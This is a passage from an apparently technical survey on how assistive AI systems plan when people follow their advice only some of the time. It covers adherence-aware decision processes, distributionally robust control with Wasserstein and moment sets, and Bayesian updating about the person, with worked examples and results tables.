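Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's main example has five states. At state 1, a doctor chooses between a new treatment (state 2) and a familiar one (state 3). Either can lead to a good outcome (state 4), which earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on, or a bad one (state 5), which earns nothing. The new treatment also earns a one-time reward of 0.1. The doctor habitually uses the familiar treatment and reaches the good outcome. If they used the new treatment, their habits would lead to the bad outcome.

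With $\gamma = 0.5$, the doctor's unassisted return is 0.5. Someone who always followed the best plan would use the new treatment, reach the good outcome and get 0.55.

To find the best advice for any $\alpha$, we work backwards. Reaching the good outcome is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. The familiar treatment leads there by habit, so it is worth half as much, or 1. After the new treatment, the doctor reaches the good outcome only by following the next recommendation, so the new treatment is worth $0.1 + \alpha$, and the assistant should recommend it only if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.9. If it does recommend it, the return is $0.5 + 0.5\,\alpha(\alpha - 0.9)$.

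The paper also gives a threshold of 0.95 for a more careless piece of advice. It also recommends the new treatment, but after the familiar treatment it recommends the step that leads to the bad outcome. A doctor who follows every recommendation never uses the familiar treatment, so the flaw doesn't affect them and they still get 0.55. A doctor who ignores the first recommendation and follows the second ends up with the bad outcome. The return is $0.5 + \alpha(\alpha - 0.95)$, so the careless advice helps only if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.95.

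| Adherence level α | Careless advice | Careful advice | Best advice for this α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.419 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.350 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

If a planner assumes full adherence and maximizes only the return from state 1, the careful advice does not increase the return it calculates. But people deviate from the plan, so the assistant needs good recommendations even for states that the plan never reaches.

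The harm grows with the horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the doctor gets 98.0 without advice, and the careless advice could add at most 0.1. If the doctor follows it nine times out of ten, they lose 17.6. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the threshold approaches 1 and the loss grows without limit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use this to prove that, for any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which ignoring non-adherence leaves the person worse off than no advice by an arbitrarily large amount.

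That theorem concerns the absolute loss, which can be large just because the rewards go on for a long time. In this example the doctor never loses more than half of their unassisted return. Longer plans can lose a larger share. Suppose a safe option returns 1, and a ten-step plan returns 1.01 if the person follows every recommendation but nothing if they begin it and then lapse. Someone who follows each recommendation with probability 0.9, and takes the safe option if they reject the first, gets 0.45 on average.

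Chess players face the same problem when the strongest move leads to a position they cannot handle. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) compares the strongest engine's moves with moves chosen for how well the player is likely to continue. The moves chosen for the player did better at every skill level when the assistant could intervene only a few times. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite a field study in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. Researchers changed the recommendation when the worker was more than 50% likely to overrule it. This cut non-adherence by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

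Partial adherence can do better than both full adherence and the baseline. If state 5 earned 2 per step instead of 0, a doctor who followed the careless advice half the time would get 0.775, compared with 0.55 for full adherence and 0.5 for none. This can happen only because the advice is no longer the best plan for the task.

### How much error in the adherence level is free

The range of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 splits into a finite number of intervals, with one best set of recommendations in each. There are only finitely many ways to assign one recommendation to each state, and the return of each is a ratio of two polynomials in $\alpha$, so any two return curves either coincide or cross a finite number of times. An error in the estimate of $\alpha$ does not reduce the return if the estimate and the true value lie in the same interval.

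One of these intervals always ends at 1, so the assistant can ignore sufficiently rare lapses if it chooses the right plan among those that are optimal under full adherence. The careful advice is best from 0.9 upwards, but the careless advice, which is also optimal at 1, falls behind as soon as $\alpha$ drops below 1. If recommending the person's own habits is optimal at some $\alpha$, it is also optimal at every lower $\alpha$.

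Grand-Clément and Pauphilet measured these intervals in two simulated problems, both with $\gamma = 0.99$. In the first, a machine wears out through a series of conditions. It earns 20 per step until it breaks and then earns nothing, and repairs cost some income. In the second, a patient moves between five levels of illness and may die. Low doses of a drug are the least unpleasant, and high doses protect best. The naive advice, meaning the best plan for someone who always follows it, was to repair the machine from the fifth condition onwards. For the patient, it was to take a low dose at the two mildest levels of illness and a high dose otherwise.

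| Problem | Baseline policy | Naive advice is best if α is at least | Largest loss compared with the best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repair | 0.88 | 13.34% |
| Patient | Always a low dose | 0.82 | 6.52% |
| Patient | Always a medium dose | 0.51 | 0.97% |
| Patient | Always a high dose | 0.20 | Close to 0% |

The three patients get the same naive advice, but the adherence it requires ranges from 0.20 to 0.82. A patient who habitually takes a high dose is fairly safe when they ignore the assistant, but one who habitually takes a low dose is in danger whenever they ignore it while seriously ill. To know how much error the advice can tolerate, designers need to know both how often people ignore it and what they do instead.

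The thresholds can make the naive advice look worse than the losses do. When the operator's baseline was instead to repair the machine only after it broke, the naive advice stayed within 0.5% of the best advice for every $\alpha$ of at least 0.35, and lost up to 4.01% below that. The losses are relative to the best advice, which never does worse than the baseline. The naive advice therefore never left the operator who made no repairs more than 13.34% below their unassisted return, and at some adherence levels it may well have helped.

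In some tasks, the best advice does not depend on $\alpha$. For example, if a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients, and no decision affects who comes next, the best recommendation for each patient is the same however often the doctor follows the advice.

### The same average, different people

The formula for $h$ assumes that people's lapses are independent from one step to the next. An adherence rate measured across a population does not show whether this is true. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the World Health Organization puts long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness as low as 50%. That figure could mean that every patient takes half their pills, or that half the patients take every pill and the rest take none.

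Whether people decide once or at each recommendation can determine whether advice helps or harms. If each person decides once whether to follow everything or nothing, the average return is $\alpha$ times the return of the plan plus $1-\alpha$ times the return of the baseline. The naive plan is then the best advice for every $\alpha$. In the five-state example, doctors average 0.5 without advice. If 80% of them follow all of the careless advice and 20% follow none of it, the average rises to 0.54. If every doctor instead follows each recommendation with probability 0.8, the average falls to 0.38. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet do not know whether their method finds the best advice for people between these extremes, whose lapses are partly correlated over time.

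People may also blend advice with other opinions instead of choosing one or the other. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a 2026 paper, considers people who combine an adviser's recommendation with their own judgment and the advice of a personal AI assistant. Suppose an adviser wants a shopkeeper to order 100 units, and the shopkeeper would order 80 without the advice. If the shopkeeper gives the advice half the weight, recommending 120 leads to an order of 100. But if the weight is actually 0.8, the shopkeeper orders 112, whereas honest advice would have led to 96. Exaggeration makes the result more sensitive to errors in the adviser's model of the person, who also can no longer learn from the recommendation what the adviser thinks is best.

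### When the adherence level or the baseline is uncertain

Suppose the assistant knows only that $\alpha$ lies in some interval. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the assistant gets the best worst-case return by planning as if $\alpha$ were at the lower end of the interval. Robust planning is usually harder than this when the set of possible people is not rectangular, as is the case here because the same $\alpha$ applies in every state.

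1. Take the best advice for the lower end. In each state, following it is at least as good as the person's habit, since otherwise the assistant would have recommended the habit.
2. Someone who follows it more often therefore does at least as well, so the lower end is the worst case for this advice.
3. No other advice can guarantee more, because none does better at the lower end.

Designers therefore need only a reliable lower bound on adherence. The guarantee also holds if $\alpha$ varies between states or over time, as long as it never falls below that bound, so it covers a person whose trust wavers. (The paper says that the lower end is the worst case for every recommendation. That is true only of some, including the best one. If $\alpha$ can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, the careless advice does worst at 0.475.)

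The assistant may also be unsure of the baseline. If the possible baselines form a convex set in each state, independently of the other states, finding the most robust advice becomes an s-rectangular robust MDP, which computers can solve efficiently for sets of the usual shapes. In the five-state example, the doctor has never used the new treatment, so the assistant cannot learn from past records what the doctor would do after it. If the doctor might do anything, the assistant has to assume that they would mishandle it, and $\alpha$ must exceed 0.9. Evidence that the doctor's own habits would lead to the good outcome at least half the time would lower this threshold to 0.8.

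The problem becomes intractable under a different restriction, where a person accepts changes to their routine in only a few situations. Suppose that the person follows the advice in at most $k$ states and that the assistant has to prepare for the worst choice of those states. Even computing the worst-case return of fixed advice is then NP-hard, and so is approximating it to within a certain constant factor. Following the advice in one state may be useful only if the person also follows it in another, so the states cannot be judged one by one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an integer program that finds the exact answer, but solving it may take exponential time.

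### Overestimating acceptance

Dieckow and Murena tested assistants that had the wrong $\alpha$. Their simulated users crossed a grid to reach a target worth 1 and lost 0.01 per step, and some landmarks attracted them while others repelled them. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions. In tests with the correct $\alpha$ on 20 random maps of the users' likes and dislikes, advice adapted to the user produced higher and more consistent returns than suggesting the best moves for the task. The advantage was largest for users who rarely accepted suggestions.

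The robust result explains part of this asymmetry. An assistant that underestimates $\alpha$ is in effect planning for the lower end of an interval that contains the true value, so its advice cannot leave the person worse off than they would be alone. This guarantee does not apply if the assistant overestimates $\alpha$.

Underestimates can still lead to higher regret than overestimates. In the two-step example, the regret from an underestimate could be several times that from an overestimate. The order is reversed in the five-state example, where the regret with the careful advice is up to 0.10 for an overestimate and up to 0.05 for an underestimate. Designers who mainly want to avoid harm should therefore lean towards a low estimate, although this sometimes means giving up most of the benefit.

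### When to say nothing

If $\alpha$ is constant, the assistant gains nothing by staying silent, because recommending what the person would do anyway has exactly the same effect. Withholding advice becomes useful when each recommendation uses up some of the person's attention, energy or trust, so that $\alpha$ depends on what the assistant has said before.

*An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) models a patient who may not follow an app's daily recommendation of either a low-burden or a high-burden activity. The patient follows it with probability $e^{-\lambda x}$, where $x$ measures how much recent effort has strained them and $\lambda$ depends on the type of activity. Following a recommendation raises $x$, and the strain later fades. A rested patient ($x = 0$) always follows the recommendation. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a patient with $x =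 1$ follows it 61% of the time, and one with $x = 2$ does so 37% of the time. Following a demanding recommendation today therefore lowers the chance that the patient will follow an important one tomorrow.

*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models the annoyance of unnecessary advice. Without advice, the simulated person always decides correctly in familiar situations but only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always right, and the person follows it with probability $\alpha$. Each piece of redundant advice multiplies $\alpha$ by 0.7. Advice that prevents a mistake moves $\alpha$ 30% of the way towards 1, as does any mistake the person makes. Five redundant pieces of advice in a row lower $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.17. If the next situation is unfamiliar, the person then decides correctly only 42% of the time even with advice, compared with 100% if the assistant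 had not given the redundant advice.

In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, 91% were correct when the assistant planned for these effects, compared with 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it gave none. In further simulations, where familiar and unfamiliar situations alternated at random, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, a smaller advantage over constant advice. That advantage disappeared when the person made mistakes in 20% or 30% of familiar situations, because the best policy was then to advise every time. Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested the model on people. It also assumes that people can tell whether they would have decided correctly without help, which seems optimistic.

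Other systems also learn to save their advice for when it matters. *Learning to Make Adherence-aware Advice* combines an adherence level with an option to defer, and gives algorithms that learn to advise only at critical moments. Dieckow and Murena's assistant behaved similarly when it could suggest nothing and the user's acceptance decayed exponentially. The assistant in *More Than Irrational* also learns when to stay silent, but any move it suggests is the best one for someone who plays perfectly, so it could still lead the user into a situation they cannot handle.

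An AI can also influence people by giving no recommendation. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a personal finance experiment in which participants choose an option, see the AI's response and then make a final choice. One group learns in advance that the AI gives recommendations only when they would be highly valuable, and otherwise shows "No advice available." People who believe this could reasonably take silence as a sign that their first choice was good enough. They may then act differently than they would have with no assistant, so a baseline measured without the assistant would be the wrong one to plan with.

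### Offering several good options

An assistant can avoid some of these predictions by offering a menu of good options, like the treatment menus of Song and Marrero. The menus' loss limit has to cover whole sequences of choices, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a loss of 0.01 at every step adds up to a total discounted loss of 1.

Their limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years is about eleven days in full health. Even the worst choices from the certified menus lost an average of 0.0067, or about two and a half days, compared with the best plan under the nominal model. Menus that ignored uncertainty met the limit for 0.2% of the patients with several admissible treatments, compared with 93.6% for menus that allowed for it.

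Menus let people follow their preferences, but they do not protect against lapses. In the five-state example, a menu with a loss limit of 0.05 could offer both treatments at state 1, since they lead to returns of 0.55 and 0.5. After either treatment, it would list only the step to the good outcome. A doctor who picks the new treatment and then falls back on habit gets 0.05, a tenth of what they would have got alone.

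One solution is to make the menu binding. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) uses a trained AI agent to select a set of actions at each step, and the person has to choose one of them. In a test where 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing wildfires, this improved their decisions. A binding menu stops people from mistakenly choosing an action outside it, but it also stops them from overruling the assistant when they have information it lacks. For example, Alibaba's workers sometimes packed orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended, because the algorithm did not account for some items being foldable.

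## Building ambiguity sets from data about people

So far we have taken the limits on a person's behaviour, such as an adherence level between 0.4 and 0.9, as given. In practice, designers have to estimate these limits from records of what people have done.

### Guarding against distributions instead of outcomes

Distributionally robust control plans against an ambiguity set of probability distributions consistent with data on people's behaviour. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2025) calls this set a key component of any distributionally robust model. The idea is older than data-driven methods, and *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) traces it to a 1958 paper by Scarf about how much stock a newspaper seller should order.

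Suppose an automated car sounds an alert 7 seconds before it has to hand control back to its driver at the end of a motorway. In ten recorded handovers, drivers took 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 seconds to take the wheel. All ten were in time, but ten recordings cannot rule out a late takeover in the future.

A planner that guards against the single worst outcome must allow for the longest time a driver could take to respond. If that is 10 seconds, it must give more than 10 seconds' warning, even if only one driver in a million is that slow. The robot in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) plans this way. It assumes that the person will respond in whatever way hurts its plan most, although designers can narrow the range of human actions it considers. A distributionally robust planner also allows for a 10-second response, but assumes that this happens no more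 often than is consistent with the data.

### Matching recorded averages

A moment set contains every distribution with the same averages as the recordings. In the example, the average takeover time is 3.4 seconds. If the only constraints are this average and that times cannot be negative, the chance of a late driver could be as high as 49%. In this worst case, the driver takes exactly 7 seconds 49% of the time and reacts instantly otherwise. If the distribution must also match the average squared time, which is 13.2, the highest possible chance of lateness falls to 11%.

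More recordings make a moment set's two averages more accurate but do not otherwise shrink the set, because very different distributions can have the same averages. Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, count this as a drawback, since some of the pessimism remains however much data there is.

Behpour and Ziebart (2015), in *A Minimax Robust Approach for Learning to Assist Users with Pointing Tasks*, applied a moment set to assistance. Their program helps people, such as those with motor impairments, point at targets on a screen. It chooses where the cursor starts without knowing which target the person wants. They treat this choice as a game in which the program picks a starting position to minimise the expected completion time, and an adversary picks the distribution of completion times to maximise it. The adversary's distribution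 must match the average time, the average squared time, and the average of time multiplied by difficulty in recordings of people pointing.

Their measure of difficulty comes from Fitts's law, an old finding that pointing time rises with the logarithm of the target's distance divided by its size. If the same layouts and targets come up as often as in the recordings, the estimated time from the assistant's chosen position $z$ on layout $x$ has the form

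$$\hat y = a + b\,\log\!\Big(\frac{\text{distance}}{\text{size}}+1\Big) + \frac{c}{\tilde p(z\mid x)},$$

where the program fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the data and $\tilde p(z \mid x)$ is how often the recordings used that position. The first two terms are the ordinary Fitts's law estimate, and the last is the adversary's contribution. It is ten times as large for a position that appears in 1% of the recordings as for one that appears in 10%, so the assistant avoids kinds of help that it has rarely seen anyone receive.

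The results for the pointing task are only illustrative. Behpour and Ziebart map the expected completion time for each starting position, but they do not report whether real users reached their targets any faster. The maps have several low points, so a search that follows the slope can stop at one that is not the lowest. Their game is useful for assistance in one way, because the recordings show people who were already receiving help.

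### Wasserstein sets

A Wasserstein set contains every distribution close to the recorded one, where closeness depends on how far the recorded values would have to move. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, suggest picturing one pile of sand reshaped into another. The work required depends on how much sand has to move and how far. In symbols,

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(\xi,\xi')\sim\Gamma}\big[\,\|\xi-\xi'\|\,\big],$$

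where $\Gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing values $\xi$ from $P$ with values $\xi'$ from $Q$. If every driver became exactly one second slower, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions would be one second.

KL divergence does not work well here because it ignores how far apart values are. By that measure, a driver who takes 4.1 seconds differs as much from the ten recordings as one who takes an hour. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that if the real times vary continuously, a KL set built directly around the recordings cannot contain the real distribution, however large the set is.

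The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains infinitely many distributions, so a computer cannot check them one by one. Duality reduces the problem to a search for a single number, $\lambda$, which acts as a price for moving probability. For $N$ recordings $\hat\xi_1,\dots,\hat\xi_N$ and a loss $\ell$, the worst-case expected loss is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sup_{\xi}\big[\ell(\xi)-\lambda\|\xi-\hat\xi_i\|\big]\Big\}.$$

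1. Fix a price $\lambda$ per second of movement.
2. For each recording separately, find the new value that does the most harm after subtracting the price of moving there.
3. Average the results and add $\lambda\varepsilon$, the price of the whole allowance.
4. Choose the $\lambda$ that makes the total lowest.

In the handover example, let the loss be 1 if the driver is late and 0 otherwise, and let $\varepsilon = 0.3$ seconds. With ten recordings, the adversary can slow the drivers by 3 seconds in total. It does the most harm by slowing the 6-second and 5-second drivers to 7 seconds each. The worst-case chance of lateness is therefore 20%, and the formula gives the same answer at $\lambda = 0.5$. With a warning of 9 seconds, the adversary needs all 3 seconds to make the slowest driver late, so the worst case falls to 10%.

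In a problem with many steps, this calculation replaces the inner minimum in the robust Bellman equation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (Yang, 2018) describes the result as a game in which an adversary picks a distribution from the ball at each step. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses the search over one multiplier at every step, which again requires rectangularity.

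Designers have to decide which responses count as close. If any two different responses are a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance is half of the L1 difference, so the L1 set with a limit of 0.2 from the earlier coding example is a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1. The Wasserstein distance helps only if designers can say that some pairs of responses are closer than others, for instance that reworking an edit is closer to accepting it than to breaking the program.

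### How much data a small radius needs

The smaller the radius, the more the planner relies on the recordings. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that with a radius of zero the planner uses the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities, and that a radius of 2 or more on the paper's scale gives classical robust optimisation.

Statistical theory can set the radius so that the ball contains the real distribution with a chosen confidence $c$. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric* (2017), a study of power grids, quotes the formula

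$$\varepsilon_N = D\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{1}{1-c}},$$

where $D$ is the largest possible distance between two values. For takeover times between 0 and 10 seconds, $D$ is 10. The table uses 95% confidence and assumes that larger samples have the same proportions as the first ten recordings.

| Recordings | Radius in seconds | Worst-case chance of lateness with a 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
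| 10 | 7.74 | 100% |
| 100 | 2.45 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% |

The two averages alone gave a limit of 11%, so with this formula even 10,000 recordings do worse than a moment set that treats its averages as exact. The power-grid study also found the formula too conservative to offer much advantage over classical robust optimisation with a reasonable amount of data. (For a single number like this one, a sharper standard bound gives a radius 45% smaller, but it shrinks at the same rate.)

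The problem is worse if each observation consists of several numbers, such as a driver's speed, gaze and grip. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a radius that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/m}$ when each observation has $m$ numbers and $m$ is above 2. Halving the radius takes four times as much data for one number and 1,024 times as much for ten.

They also explain why the theoretical radius is larger than it has to be. The constants in the proof are loose, and the formula does not depend on what the recordings look like. The worst-case cost can also be a valid upper limit even when the real distribution lies outside the ball. They therefore recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, planning with part of the data and checking the result on the rest.

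Many planners go further and treat the radius as a setting to adjust. Gracia and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, all earlier sampling-based motion planners with Wasserstein sets did this, probably because a guaranteed radius takes too much data and computation. Their planner computes a guaranteed radius for physical disturbances by learning several low-dimensional sets instead of one high-dimensional set. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to choose the set's centre and radius from the context, so the planner can be more cautious in some situations than in others. A tuned or learned radius can work well, but the 95% in the formula no longer applies to it.

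### People who change when the assistant does

The statistical guarantee covers only sampling error. It assumes the recordings are independent draws from the distribution the controller will face. This assumption is often reasonable for wind or sensor noise, which do not depend on the plan, but less so for people, who respond to the help they get.

Suppose the car's designers have a million recordings of drivers who received a 7-second warning, and then lengthen the warning to 12 seconds. If drivers relax and all take one second longer, the new distribution is 1 second away from the old one, about 40 times the radius in the table. More data from the old system would shrink the radius and leave the new distribution even further outside the set.

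Bahari Kordabad, Vlahakis and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Control for Interacting Agents under Logical Constraints*, treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately. They use a Wasserstein set for random disturbances, for which they have data. For the other agents, they assume only that the unpredictable part of each agent's behaviour stays within a known range, and they design the controller for the worst behaviour in that range. This avoids a false statistical guarantee about the other agents but makes the controller more cautious.

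The set can also depend on what the assistant does. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a person's response by a separate distribution for each recommendation and context. The car could have a separate ambiguity set for takeover times at each warning length. But if it tries ten lengths equally often, each set gets a tenth of the data and has a radius about 3.2 times as large as a single set built from all the data. The designers also learn nothing about lengths the car never tries unless they assume something about how behaviour changes between lengths. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) says there is little literature on models in which decisions change probabilities.

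When an assistant keeps retraining on people's latest behaviour, each new decision may change that behaviour again. Suppose the slowest drivers take 3 seconds plus half the length of the warning they get, and the car gives the warning that they needed last time. They take 5 seconds after a 4-second warning and 5.5 seconds after a 5-second one. The warning gets closer to 6 seconds but stays too short, because only a 6-second warning produces drivers who need exactly that long. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) looks for self-consistent decisions, meaning those that are the best choice given the behaviour they themselves cause. Such a decision may not exist. For example, if drivers took 3 seconds plus the whole length of the warning, no warning would be long enough.

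*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) estimates Wasserstein sets from how the people in a sample react to predictions, instead of fixing the sets in advance. It warns that these people may confirm the predictions even while the wider population proves them wrong. For retraining, it recommends combining the initial model with all samples collected since, including those that earlier predictions have changed.

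### Sets for human decisions

*Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) builds an ambiguity set for human decisions that react to a vehicle. In the paper's simulation, an automated vehicle and a human driver approach a crossing, each 15 metres away and travelling at 20 km/h. The human either brakes or drives through, with probabilities that depend on how soon each will reach the crossing. The vehicle learns these probabilities from examples and plans against a KL set around its estimate, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. The probability that the vehicle comes too close to the human must be at most 10%.

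| Planner | Examples | Expected cost | Vehicle crosses first | Comes too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against every possible decision | None | 188.55 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 1,000 | 45.32 | 50.0% | About 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 1 million | 30.50 | 50.3% | 0.12% |
| Distributionally robust | 1 billion | 24.36 | 55.9% | 1.22% |
| Knows the true probabilities | None | 18.85 | 58.8% | 2.92% |

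Most of the improvement comes with the first thousand examples. Börve and colleagues infer that some very unlikely human decisions had worsened the fully robust planner's performance. After that, improvement is slow, which they suspect is because their bounds are too cautious.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the results suggest. With a million examples, the formulas guarantee a 67% chance that the set contains the human's real probabilities in a random situation, after allowing a 5% chance of an unlucky sample. The guarantee rises to 90% with a billion examples, and there is none with a thousand. It also requires the random situation to come from the same source as the examples, but a vehicle that plans its own route chooses which situations to enter. The simulated human followed the same kind of formula that the vehicle was fitting, so the test included sampling error but no misspecification.

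Similar sets can cover what people want as well as what they do. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places a Wasserstein set around the reward learned from human preferences, which is used to train a language model. Increasing the set's radius makes training rely less on the learned reward and protects more against errors on responses unlike those that people have rated. The method is meant to address the problem in the earlier example of flattering answers.

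### Widening the set after bad predictions

A fixed radius is too large when the human model is working well and may be too small when it is not. Sung, Kim and Hovakimyan (2024), in *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, let the radius follow the model's recent errors. At each step, their controller estimates the gap $\hat\Delta$ between what another driver did and what the model predicted, along with the uncertainty of that estimate, $\Sigma$. It then computes

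$$F=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{l=1}^{m}\hat\Delta_{k-l}^{\top}\,\Sigma_{k-l}^{-1}\,\hat\Delta_{k-l}},\qquad \varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\max}\tanh(\tau F),$$

where $k$ is the current step. $F$ is the typical size of the last $m$ errors relative to their uncertainty, and the function $\tanh$ rises from 0 and levels off at 1. In the tests, $m$ was 30 steps, or three seconds, with $\varepsilon_{\max}=5$ and $\tau=1$. An $F$ of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.5, and an $F$ of 1 gives 3.8.

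In 20 simulations, a car was turning left at an intersection. The car's model assumed that another vehicle would keep its speed and steering constant, but that vehicle turned left too.

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Computing time compared with the first controller |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the behaviour model | 0% | Same |
| Always uses the largest radius | 75% | 150% more |
| Adapts the radius to recent errors | 100% | 40% more |

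Too much caution was dangerous because the controller with the largest radius sometimes found no plan that met its constraints, or did not find one in time. Its average cost was 3,714, compared with 295 for the adaptive controller. But the adaptive controller also had a better method for estimating the other vehicle's position and speed, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the radius.

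The method still has settings to tune. If the assumed noise levels were exactly right, random errors alone would give a perfect model an $F$ of about 1.4, and the radius would already be 89% of its maximum. The radius also grows only after the model has started to fail, so it offers little protection against the first failure.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) similarly adapts a safety margin, keeping a robot further from people when their behavior is less certain. In a simulated crowd, the robot stayed within its probabilistic safety limits, while a robot using a standard safety filter behaved unsafely. A Bayesian assistant can instead represent low confidence in the model by lowering its estimate of $\beta$.

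### Keeping every likely movement in view

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, use a model's probabilities only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones. Their robot predicts where a walking person could go as follows:

1. From the current belief about the person's goal, find every action with a probability (or probability density) of at least $\delta$.
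2. Treat all of these actions as equally possible and discard the rest.
3. For each remaining action, work out the person's new position and the belief that the robot would then hold.
4. Repeat from each new position and belief, and plan a route that avoids every position the person could reach.

Suppose the robot's model assumes a person is heading for one of two goals, and gives a probability of 0.4 to a step towards each goal and 0.2 to a step straight ahead between them. The person is actually walking to a third place, midway between the two. A straight step is equally likely under both goals, so it leaves the robot's belief unchanged. The model gives five straight steps in a row a probability of 0.03%, and a planner that ignores such unlikely paths may drive into the person. With $\delta = 0.1$, the reachability method treats a straight step as possible every time.

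Bansal and colleagues tested a case like this in simulation. A robot with an ordinary Bayesian predictor collided with the person, while one with the reachability predictor went around them safely. Tests with a real robot and a human participant confirmed the difference. The reachability predictor also left the robot more room to move than it would have had if it avoided everywhere the person could physically reach.

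Even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, the prediction covers the real person as long as every action they would take with probability at least $\delta$ also has probability at least $\delta$ under the robot's belief. With $\delta = 0.25$ in the example above, the robot would discard the straight step and lose this protection. The method also doesn't assign a probability to each position, so a planner cannot use it to weigh a small risk against a long delay.

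The same calculation can show how long a robot should remain cautious while it learns. In one example, the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to the person walking straight and 0.9 to the person moving at random. If the person is walking straight, with small deviations, the robot takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to raise the first probability to 0.9, depending on how informative the person's movements are. The robot can plan for both behaviors until 11.2 seconds have passed.

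## Assistants that learn about the person by Bayesian updating

A Bayesian assistant assigns a probability to each kind of person it might be helping, updates those probabilities as it watches the actual person, and looks for the plan that does best on average. This differs from planning for the least favourable kind of person, which takes unlikely kinds as seriously as likely ones.

### Updating after each action

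Let $\phi$ stand for everything that shapes the person's behaviour apart from their goal $\theta$, such as their biases, habits and adherence level. The assistant starts with a prior, $p_0(\theta,\phi)$. When the person takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ after the assistant's move $a^R_t$, the new belief is

$$p_{t+1}(\theta,\phi)\;\propto\;p_t(\theta,\phi)\;\hat h(a_t \mid s_t, a^R_t;\theta,\phi),$$

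rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Maximum likelihood would keep only the best-fitting values, whereas the Bayesian assistant keeps them all and chooses the plan with the highest return averaged over the belief.

In the two-step example, suppose the adherence level $\alpha$ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. Always suggesting right returns 0.44 if $\alpha$ is 0.3 and 0.86 if it is 0.9, so the average is 0.65 and the assistant suggests right. If the person follows the first suggestion, the probability that $\alpha$ is 0.9 rises to 0.75. If they also go right at the second state, it rises only to 0.81, because someone who ignored the second suggestion might have gone right anyway.

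The assistant learns nothing from some suggestions. This person goes left by habit at the first state, so their response to "left" is the same whatever $\alpha$ is. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 with probability 0.9 and 0.9 with probability 0.1. Suggesting right then returns 0.482 on average, which is less than 0.5, so an assistant that considers only the current task suggests left. It does the same in every later task and never finds out whether this person has the higher $\alpha$. Suggesting right once would lower the expected return on that task by 0.018. If the person followed, the assistant would have good reason to suggest right again, and the expected gain on the next task alone is about 0.022. To plan well, the assistant therefore has to consider what it will learn from each suggestion.

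As a shortcut, Dieckow and Murena's belief assistant draws several possible users from its belief, works out the best advice for each, and chooses a suggestion at random, with probability proportional to the number of those users it is best for. It then updates its belief, assuming that the person mixes advice with habit, as in the adherence-aware MDP. If $\alpha$ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, this assistant would suggest right only half the time, even though right is better on average. The randomness sometimes helps, because it can produce an informative suggestion by accident.

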